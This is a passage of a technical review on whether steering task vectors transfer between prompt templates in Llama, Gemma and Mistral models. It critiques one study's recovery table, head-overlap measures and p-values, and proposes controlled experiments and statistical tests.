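Davidson and colleagues used one question-and-answer layout throughout, so they did not compare prompt templates. Their closest comparison was between short and longer instructions, which selected nearly the same heads. Rewording may therefore leave the heads mostly unchanged. If so, the overlap in heads would be high for most pairs of templates like Nadaf's and would vary too little to predict much.

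Larger changes to the prompt show that head overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a vector to work. Vectors from instructions and from demonstrations can both induce a task on bare prompts, although most of their heads differ. Opiełka and colleagues found the same top heads whether they patched activations between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts or within one format, yet those heads' outputs from open-ended prompts barely helped on multiple choice.

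In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues extracted instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy came close to what the vectors achieved in the post-trained versions, although base models generally produce weaker instruction vectors themselves. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. A model can therefore respond well to a vector that it would not have produced from the same instructions. Similarly, template B might yield poor vectors even if vectors from template A work well under it.

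### How the choice of heads affects overlap

Overlap between templates also depends on how researchers choose the heads, so two studies could report quite different overlaps for the same pair of templates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads in Gemma-2-2B by the size of their output, with and without first subtracting a baseline. The two rankings share only five or six of their top ten heads. Without the subtraction, heads rank higher if their output is large for reasons unrelated to the task, and the resulting capital-city vector scores zero at every strength.

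Opiełka and colleagues found that most heads have a causal effect near zero and only a few have a clear one. The lower-ranked heads in a top 20 may therefore barely differ from those just outside it, and a new sample of prompts could change which ones are included. Coverage is less sensitive to this than a count of shared heads, because heads with tiny effects hardly change the sum.

Measuring the effects by patching is slow, since every head needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ranking them on 25 prompts for each of Nadaf's 96 templates would take about 2.5 million runs. Gradients are much faster. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) estimates the effect of a head as

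$$\widehat{\mathrm{CIE}}(a) = \nabla_a f(\tilde p)[y] \cdot (\bar a - a)$$

Here $a$ is the head's output on the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, and $\bar a$ is its average output on clean prompts. The gradient measures how the probability of the right answer $y$ responds to a small change in the head's output. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every head at once, which reduces the 2.5 million runs to 2,400 pairs of passes. The estimate assumes that the probability changes linearly as the output moves from $a$ to $\bar a$, so the top heads are worth checking by actual patching.

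In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) chose heads for instruction vectors with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers to estimate how much each component contributed. They report that this is much more efficient and more accurate. They also found that distributed steering worked better than adding everything into one vector. A single head-sum vector may therefore perform poorly partly because of how researchers added it, even if they chose the right heads.

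### Patching between steered runs

Nadaf looks for the layers at which transfer takes place and does not study individual heads. The experiment compares two steered runs, one with the vector from the correct template and one with a vector from another template for the same task. Nadaf copies the residual stream at one layer from one run to the other and measures the share of outputs that are correct, which the paper calls *recovery*. The paper does not make clear which run supplies the activation and which receives it.

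The table gives the highest recovery at any layer. The second column is in-template accuracy averaged over the six models, and a dash means Nadaf skipped the task.

| Task | Steering accuracy | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | Gemma Base | Gemma Instruct | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Past tense | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
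| English to Spanish | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Antonym | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Capital city | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| First letter | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object colour | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Hypernym | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capitalise | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 | – | 0.07 |
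| Synonym | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reverse word | 0.13 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Opposite sentiment | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |

Nadaf concludes that recovery confirms which tasks are easy and which are hard. This holds for plurals and past tense, which are easy, and for reversed words and sentiment, which are hard. English to Spanish is a clear exception, since its vectors steer all six models well but recovery never exceeds 0.20. On Gemma Instruct, capital-city vectors reach an in-template accuracy of 0.98, but recovery is zero.

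The numbers are also less precise than they look. Every value is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests that Nadaf used 15 test prompts for each case instead of the 50 described in the paper. Recovery is surprisingly high in some cases, such as 0.93 for first letters on Llama Base, where no template's vector exceeds 0.46 on its own prompts. Taking the best result over layers and template pairs inflates recovery, but probably not by enough to explain this gap, so the experiment may have measured something other than ordinary accuracy.

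Nadaf finds that recovery is highest near the layers where steering works best. But on Llama Instruct, recovery is high at layers 24 to 32, while the best steering layer averages 11.5. High recovery in the last layers is not very informative, because the residual stream there already largely determines the next token. The stream also contains the output of every earlier head and multilayer perceptron, so the experiment can't show which heads are involved at any layer.

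### Writing answers or redirecting processing

Nadaf proposes that task vectors act in two ways. In Mistral, the vector causes later layers to write the answer in a form that vocabulary projection can decode. In Llama and Gemma, it changes either which tokens the attention heads attend to or how the multilayer perceptrons respond, without making the answer decodable in the intermediate layers.

The main evidence is how vocabulary projections change after steering. On Mistral Instruct, at the most responsive layer and template, steering adds more than 0.90 to the share of prompts whose ten highest-scoring tokens include the right answer on seven of 11 tasks. On Llama and Gemma, the share barely changes on tasks where no answer is readable in the unsteered model.

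The contrast between the model families is weaker than it first seems. On capital cities, the increase on Mistral Instruct is only 0.078, which is also the highest share on Llama Base, one of Nadaf's main examples of redirection. Nadaf acknowledges such exceptions and describes the division as a tendency between families. On Llama, the change in the projections correlates strongly with steering accuracy across all 12 tasks, so Llama's vectors may also make answers readable on tasks that Nadaf's comparison leaves out.

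Nadaf cites two further results in support, but neither separates Mistral from the other two families. Average recovery in the patching experiment is 0.28 to 0.30 on Llama, 0.18 to 0.22 on Mistral and 0.10 to 0.21 on Gemma, so Mistral falls between the two families that supposedly work alike. The correlation between vector length and transfer is positive only on Mistral Instruct, where it is weak.

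Nadaf inferred the two modes from these measurements without testing any heads, and named head-level patching as a next step. When vocabulary projection can decode the answer, we know that later layers have written it, but not whether they did so because some heads attended to different positions. When it can't, attention may have been redirected, or the answer may be in a form that the projection can't decode.

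### Holding attention fixed

The formula for attention shows how a vector could redirect a head. Adding $\alpha v$ at the last token changes what the next layer's heads look for. Leaving out normalisation, the score for each earlier position $i$ changes by

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{\alpha\, v W_{QK}\, x_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For instance, the antonym vector might make a head attend more to "clean" in "The opposite of clean is". The change depends on $x_i$, the model's representation of "clean", which can differ between this template and "antonym(clean) =". The same vector could therefore redirect a head to the right word under one template but not under another.

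One can test this by holding the attention patterns fixed.

1. Run the model on a bare prompt in B without steering, and save every head's attention pattern at the last token in the layers after the insertion point.
2. Add the vector and run the model again, but force each of those heads to use its saved pattern.
3. Compare the accuracy with ordinary steering and with no steering.

The vector enters only at the last token, so steering changes nothing at earlier positions. If the attention patterns are fixed, later heads get the same information from those positions as they would without steering. The vector can still act through the multilayer perceptrons and through the information the heads get from the last token.

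The share of the improvement that depends on changes in attention is

$$\frac{\text{steered} - \text{steered with fixed patterns}}{\text{steered} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 0.10 without steering, 0.80 with steering, and 0.30 with steering and fixed attention patterns. Fixing the patterns then removes 0.50 of the 0.70 gain, a share of 71%. If Llama and Gemma vectors work by redirecting attention and Mistral's do not, this share should be much larger on Llama and Gemma than on Mistral. A small share on all three families would count against redirected attention but not against Nadaf's whole proposal, which also allows for changes in the multilayer perceptrons.

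A variation of this test applies to failed transfer. If A's vector fails on B but B's own vector works, one can add A's vector while forcing the heads to use the attention patterns from a run with B's vector. Both runs use the same prompt, so the token positions match. If accuracy recovers, A's vector failed because it didn't make the heads attend to the right positions. A control run should use B's patterns with no vector, since the patterns alone might restore accuracy. Scoring only the first generated token keeps the test simple, because the runs may diverge after that.

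### Patching single heads between templates

Patching one head at a time would show whether the same heads produce interchangeable outputs under templates A and B. For each head, one averages the output at the last token separately for prompts with demonstrations in A and in B. One then inserts each average on its own into B prompts with shuffled answers and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises.

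| Effect of the head's output from B | Effect of its output from A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The head writes something usable under both templates |
| Large | Small | The head matters in B, but what it writes under A does not work there |
| Small | Large | The head writes the task under A but hardly does so under B |

The head's output for a different task in A should serve as a control for the answer format. The experiment needs many prompts because a typical top head in Davidson and colleagues' study changes the probability by only one or two percentage points.

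The same runs can show which tokens the heads attend to. Positions don't line up between templates of different lengths, so one should add up each head's attention by token role: demonstrated inputs, demonstrated answers, template words, line breaks and the query. If a head attends mostly to answers under template A and to template words under template B, but its outputs under the two templates are interchangeable, then transfer does not require matching attention patterns.

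### Testing overlap against the remainder

Head overlap might correlate with transfer just because some source vectors are weak. If the model barely picks up the task from demonstrations in template A, the ranking of heads under A will be noisy. A's top heads will then overlap little with those of any other template, and A's vector will also work badly under every template.

A fair test would therefore check whether overlap predicts the part of a vector's accuracy that source quality and target difficulty leave unexplained. For each task, one would compute coverage for all 56 directed pairs of templates and correlate it with this unexplained part. Coverage, like transfer, can differ between A to B and B to A, whereas a count of shared heads is the same in both directions. To judge significance, one should shuffle the eight template labels instead of the 56 values, because each template appears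 in 14 pairs.

The test should include only heads that could have contributed to the vector. Nadaf's capital-city vectors for Llama Base work best at layer 6.5 on average, so they usually contain nothing from the many heads in later layers. Including those heads would show whether the model handles demonstrations similarly under both templates, but not whether the two vectors come from the same heads. The overlap between head rankings from two halves of the same template's prompts would give an upper limit on the overlap to expect between different templates.

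## How to test the explanations against each other

Most of the results so far fit more than one explanation. The same template can have a weak vector, unusual wording and a noisy ranking of attention heads, and each of these would then correlate with poor transfer. To separate the explanations, a study should record what each one predicts before adding any vector to prompts in another template.

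| Explanation | What to measure before the transfer test | Prediction for a new pair, A to B | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Cosine between A's and B's vectors at one layer | A's vector comes closer to the accuracy of B's own vector when the cosine is higher | Accuracy does not follow cosine, even in a set of templates whose cosines vary widely |
| Source quality | How far A's vector raises accuracy on A | Strong vectors beat weak ones on every target | The ranking of source vectors changes from target to target, and a repeat gives the same changes |
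| Answer promotion | How often the unsteered model, under B, scores the right answer above the task's other answers | Accuracy on B does not exceed this share | Steering corrects many prompts on which the unsteered model preferred another of the task's answers |
| Shared wording | Share of words, and final token, that A and B have in common | More overlap gives better transfer | Rewriting B to share A's words changes nothing |
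| Format features | Whether A and B require the same language and answer type | On a mismatch, the model does the right task in A's format | Mismatched pairs do as well as matched ones, or their errors show no trace of A's format |
| Attention heads | Share of the causal effect in B that A's top heads cover | Higher coverage gives better transfer than source and target alone would predict | Pairs with low coverage transfer just as well |

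Some of these explanations can be true together. Source quality concerns how well A's vector works on average, while cosine similarity, wording, format and attention heads concern whether A suits B in particular. Differences in source quality could explain most of the variation, while format mismatches explain the worst failures.

Predictions written down before an experiment are useful even when they turn out wrong. Nadaf recorded an expected range of in-template accuracy for each of the 12 tasks before running any model. All 12 averages were above their expected ranges, and plurals reached 0.96 instead of the expected 0.30 to 0.50. None of the studies discussed here published similar predictions for transfer between particular templates.

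### A template set that separates the factors

In Nadaf's templates, the arrow appears only in the symbolic style and the question mark only in questions, so we can't separate an effect of the ending from an effect of the style. Language and answer type don't vary. Cheng and Kriegeskorte come closer to a factorial design, in which every setting of one factor occurs with every setting of the others. They group their pairs of prompts by whether both ask about the same attribute of a text and whether each question is open or specific.

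A set for testing transfer could vary five factors with two settings each:

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Word: {X}. Antonym: | Antonym for {X}: |
| Final token | Colon | Arrow |
| Answer type | The word itself | The letter of one of four options, listed at the start |
| Language | English | Spanish, as in "Palabra: {X}. Antónimo:" |
| Name of the task | Antonym | Answer |

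Each combination of settings gives one template, such as "Answer for {X} →", for a total of 32 per task. The final token should be identical in both languages. This is easier with Spanish than with French, where a space before the colon can change how the model tokenizes the text. Translation is a poor task for this design because the language of the answer is part of the task.

In a full set of 32, each template has exactly one partner for every combination of differences. For example, one partner differs only in the final token, and another differs in both language and answer type. Source and target effects therefore cancel out in any comparison between groups of pairs defined by these combinations.

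The same cancellation works for a single factor. Let $a_{WL}$ be the average accuracy of vectors from word-answer templates on letter-answer templates, and likewise for the other combinations. The benefit of a matching answer type is

$$\frac{(a_{WW} + a_{LL}) - (a_{WL} + a_{LW})}{2}$$

In an invented example, accuracy is 0.80 for word to word, 0.50 for letter to letter, 0.30 for word to letter and 0.60 for letter to word. The benefit of matching templates is (1.30 − 0.90) / 2 = 0.20. The gap between 0.30 and 0.60 shows only that letter templates are harder targets or produce better vectors, not that transfer itself works better in one direction.

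Testing every vector on every template takes 1,024 runs per task, or 12,288 for 12 tasks. Nadaf's search over layers and strengths took about 98,000 runs per model. With the layer and strength fixed in advance, a test of the larger template set could use 200 items instead of 50 and two vectors per template, and still need about as many prompts as Nadaf's search. Nadaf estimates 10 to 18 hours of steering per model on one H100 GPU, though multiple-choice prompts would take more time because they are longer. The supply of words is a harder constraint. For example, there are fewer than 200 countries, so the capitals task would need a smaller test set.

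### Counting the observations

Each of the eight templates is the source of seven pairs and the target of another seven, so the 56 pairs for a task are not independent observations. They also have only 28 different cosines, because cosine is the same in both directions.

Nadaf also counts every pair once per layer in the pooled correlations. Counted this way, the correlation of -0.20 on Mistral Base has a p-value of about $10^{-96}$. The table shows how the p-value of this same correlation depends on what counts as one observation.

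| One observation is | Number | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A pair at one layer | 10,752 | $10^{-96}$ |
| A directed pair | 672 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| A template | 96 | 0.05 |
| A task | 12 | 0.5 |

None of these counts is exactly right. But the pooled correlation largely reflects differences between tasks, so 12 is probably the most realistic.

#### Fixing the layer

The simplest remedy for the repeated layers is to use only one layer per task. A study could choose that layer and the strength on a few pilot templates, then leave those templates out of the analysis. All templates for a task should use the same layer, because a cosine between vectors from different layers means little.

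Adjusting for depth afterwards is less reliable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) correlated the effect of steering with a measure of how readable the right answer is in the unsteered model, over five groups of prompts and 26 layers. The rank correlation was 0.78. Both quantities rise with depth, and after adjusting for layer number the correlation was 0.51, although this is an ordinary correlation and not strictly comparable with the first.

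The adjustment assumes that readability rises in a straight line, but readability stays at zero up to layer 15 and then climbs steeply. The p-value, below $10^{-9}$, also still depends on treating all 130 combinations of group and layer as independent. Billa acknowledges a similar weakness in the paper's permutation test, which shuffles layers freely although neighbouring layers behave alike.

#### Shuffling templates instead of pairs

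A permutation test compares the real result with results from shuffled data, so the shuffled data must keep the dependence between pairs. Nadaf's tests destroy this dependence by shuffling the match between cosine and accuracy pair by pair.

Suppose one of eight templates has a vector that points away from the others, so all 14 of its pairs have low cosines. Suppose also that one template is a weak source, so the seven pairs where it is the source have low accuracy. If these are the same template, all seven inaccurate pairs have low cosines, which looks like strong evidence that cosine matters. A test that shuffles the pairs individually would put all seven among the 14 low-cosine pairs only about once in 68,000 shuffles, so it would give a very small p-value for a coincidence that has a one-in-eight chance of happening.

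A test that respects the templates has three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between the predictor and the accuracy that source and target effects leave unexplained.
2. Reassign the template labels at random in the table of predictor values, moving each template's row and column together, and leave the accuracies alone.
3. Recompute the correlation, repeat many times, and count how often it is at least as strong as the real one.

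Eight templates have 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. If every task uses the same 32 frames, each reassignment should apply to all tasks at once, because a frame that is unusual for one task may be unusual for all of them.

#### One model for all pairs

Source effects, target effects and separate slopes for each task can go into a single regression. For task $k$, with $p_{A \to B}$ as the probability of a right answer and $x_{AB}$ as the predictor,

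$$\log \frac{p_{A \to B}}{1 - p_{A \to B}} = \mu_k + s_A + t_B + (\beta + b_k)\, x_{AB}$$

The left side is the log-odds. Each task has its own source effects $s_A$ and target effects $t_B$. The slope for each task is the average slope $\beta$ plus that task's deviation $b_k$. If $\beta$ is near zero and the deviations are large, the predictor matters for some tasks, but we can't use it on a new task without knowing the direction of its effect there.

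Source quality needs a separate test because it is the same for all of A's pairs, so $s_A$ already absorbs it and it can't be the predictor $x_{AB}$. The test is whether the accuracy of A's vector on A predicts the source effect estimated from the *other* templates. Braun's measures of agreement and separability belong in the same test. Zero-shot and five-shot accuracy in B can likewise be tested against the target effects.

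### Predicting new templates and tasks

A regression can fit its own data well and still predict poorly for a new template. Randomly splitting the template pairs into fitting and test sets doesn't solve this. If A to B is in the fitting set and A to C is in the test set, the fitting data already includes information about how good A's vector is. The fitting set may also contain C to A, which has the same cosine as A to C.

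The fitting set should therefore contain no pair that involves a test template. With 32 templates, holding out eight leaves 552 pairs for fitting and 56 pairs in which both templates are new. The other 384 pairs mix old and new templates, and a study should report them separately or drop them. The split can be repeated with a different eight each time, so that every template is held out once. To test prediction on new tasks, one fits the model on 11 tasks and predicts the twelfth using only the average slope $\beta$.

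A useful predictor of transfer should beat a baseline guess based on A's in-template accuracy and B's zero-shot accuracy, since both are easy to measure.

#### How much accuracy falls on new concepts

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest held-out test of steering forecasts. The researchers generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They crossed 150 concepts, such as using emojis or giving a warning, with 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each response as successful, too weakly steered, or too strongly steered to make sense.

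Fan and colleagues run the first few generated tokens through the model with and without steering and compare the activations at several layers. A classifier made of decision trees then predicts the label from this comparison. Its score, macro-F1, averages performance over the three labels, so always guessing the most common label could not score above 0.33.

For mean-difference vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.72 on 30 concepts absent from its training data. For vectors from trained classifiers, the scores on these two tests were 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.65 to 0.69, respectively. Without the held-out concepts, the study would have reported only the higher scores. Successes were also the hardest label to predict, with 20% to 37% of them misclassified as weak steering.

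This method can't replace the predictors in the table above, because it requires running the steered model on the target prompt, and the classifier got more than 75% of its information from the first two generated tokens. On a one-word task, the model has usually given its answer by then. The method is more useful for long responses, where it found steering strengths that worked almost as often as those found by exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as much text.

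#### A forecast from the unsteered model

Billa's measure can be computed before any steering. It applies vocabulary projection at every layer of the unsteered model and records how often the right answer is the top token. It has no fitted parameters, so it cannot overfit.

To test whether readability predicts the effect of steering, Billa built sets of prompts with two possible answers, using a consistent template and about 22 prompts per answer. Across 24 such sets, the highest readability at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on each of five models. Across sets that differed in prompt format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18. This is a good reason to control the template, since uncontrolled differences can hide a strong relationship as well as create a false one.

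Part of the 0.86 to 0.91 correlation comes from concepts with no readable answer and no steering effect. Among concepts with readability above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 on three models, but only about 0.5 on the other two, which have 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The measure probably doesn't carry over to task vectors. Billa suggests that steering will have little effect if readability stays below 0.05 at every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B Base, the right colour of an object is among the top ten tokens for at most 2.4% of Nadaf's unsteered prompts, so it is the top token for no more than 2.4%. Yet Nadaf's vectors work on this task. Nadaf counts 10 of 72 combinations of task and model in which steering works although the answer is almost never readable.

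The likely reason is that the two studies steer towards different kinds of output. Billa's vectors push every prompt towards one fixed answer, such as "Paris", and work at late layers. Nadaf's vectors must produce a different answer for each input, and they work at early layers, which leaves later layers to compute the answer. Researchers running a transfer study should include readability under template B as a candidate predictor of the target effect, but they should not expect Billa's correlations.

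### The noise ceiling

No predictor can explain random error, so researchers need to know how much of the variation in accuracy is real. With 50 test items, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07.

To estimate the noise, one can extract two vectors for each template from separate prompts, with no inputs or demonstrations in common, and test them on separate sets of words. This gives two measurements of each pair's remainder, the part that source and target effects leave unexplained. If the correlation between the two measurements is $\rho$, even a perfect predictor would on average correlate with a single measurement at no more than

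$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose the true remainders have a standard deviation of 0.05, errors are independent, and the vectors contain no noise. Then the ceiling depends on the number of test items as follows.

| Test items | Standard error near 0.5 | Highest expected correlation | Share of variation a perfect predictor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.82 | 67% |
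| 400 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 80% |

With 50 items, a predictor that explains 20% of the total variation would account for 60% of the explainable variation. The real ceiling on explainable variation may be somewhat higher when all vectors are tested on the same words, because a difficult word lowers every vector's accuracy and so becomes part of the target effect. The two measurements need different words, since they could otherwise agree only because a particular word happens to suit a particular vector.

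The duplicate vectors also correct the cosine. Noise makes two vectors look less alike than they are, and an estimate of the cosine without noise is

$$\frac{\cos(v_A, v_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(v_A, v_A')\,\cos(v_B, v_B')}}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_A'$ are the two vectors from template A. If both templates have a same-template cosine of 0.8, a measured cosine of 0.6 between their vectors becomes 0.75 after correction. If the corrected value is close to 1, the templates produce nearly the same direction. The correction becomes unstable when the same-template cosines are low, so such templates need more extraction prompts.

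### When two predictors move together

The numbers below are invented. Templates P and Q use common phrasing and have strong vectors, while R and S use odd phrasing and have weak ones. Overlap is the share of words two templates have in common.

| Source | Target | Number of pairs | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | The other of P and Q | 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| P or Q | R or S | 4 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
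| R or S | P or Q | 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| R or S | The other of R and S | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between overlap and accuracy is 0.58, and accuracy is 0.1 higher for each additional 0.1 of overlap. This association disappears when the regression includes source quality. Vectors from P and Q score 0.80 whether the overlap is 0.6 or 0.4, and vectors from R and S score 0.40 whether it is 0.4 or 0.2.

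The regression can't show that wording doesn't matter. Common phrasing may be what makes the vectors from P and Q strong. In that case, wording affects transfer through source quality, and controlling for source quality hides the effect. The regression would give the same numbers if phrasing and vector quality were unrelated and coincided only by chance in these four templates.

Two interventions distinguish these cases. The first keeps R's vector and rewrites P to use more of R's words, which raises the overlap between P and R from 0.4 to 0.6. If overlap itself helped as much as the raw trend suggests, accuracy would rise from 0.40 to 0.60. If accuracy instead rises to 0.42, and a control rewrite that changes as many words in P without adding any of R's gives 0.41, then overlap has little or no direct effect.

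The other intervention is to reword R in the common phrasing and extract its vector again. If the new vector scores 0.75 on P, the wording of the source matters because it produces a better vector. If it still scores 0.40, the link between wording and quality was a coincidence, at least for this template.

In real data, in-template accuracy is only a noisy measure of source quality, so including it removes only part of the false effect of overlap. The source effects $s_A$ avoid this problem because they absorb everything that A's pairs have in common. Strongly correlated predictors also make estimates imprecise. When two predictors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each slope is 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. Making up for that takes about five times as much independent data, and adding pairs from the same few templates won't help much.

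### Which intervention to run first

The best first experiment varies the quality of A's vector while keeping templates A and B fixed. This quality is the strongest known predictor, and it may correlate with all the others. The experiment also needs no new templates.

One can lower a vector's quality by shuffling, for example, 25%, 50% and 75% of the demonstrated answers and extracting a new vector each time. This keeps the wording, final token, language and answer type the same. If accuracy on B falls along with accuracy on other templates, vector quality affects transfer to B, though other factors may affect it too.

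A sharper test compares the degraded vectors with intact ones that have the same average score. Suppose a degraded vector from a strong template and an intact vector from a weak template both average 0.50 on a common set of targets that excludes B. If only source quality matters, they should do about equally well on B. If the intact one scores 0.50 on B and the degraded one 0.25, and a second extraction gives the same gap, something about the pairing of templates matters too. Matching the vectors on common targets is better than matching each on its own template, because those templates may differ in difficulty.

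The next test then depends on the kind of errors on B. If the answers are right but in the wrong language or layout, swapping the format parts is the more informative test. If the answers themselves are wrong but B's own vector works, forcing the attention patterns from B's vector is more informative. If B's own vector also fails, neither test is likely to reveal much.

Besides using fitted maps, Cheng and Kriegeskorte insert the activation that the model actually produces under the target prompt into a run with the original prompt. This gives an upper bound on what replacing one activation with an approximation can recover. The equivalent test for task vectors is to take the last token's activation from a prompt in B with demonstrations and insert it at the same layer of the bare prompt in B with the same query. If accuracy is still low, the limit comes from intervening on only one token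 at one layer, and a better vector from A should not be expected to overcome it.
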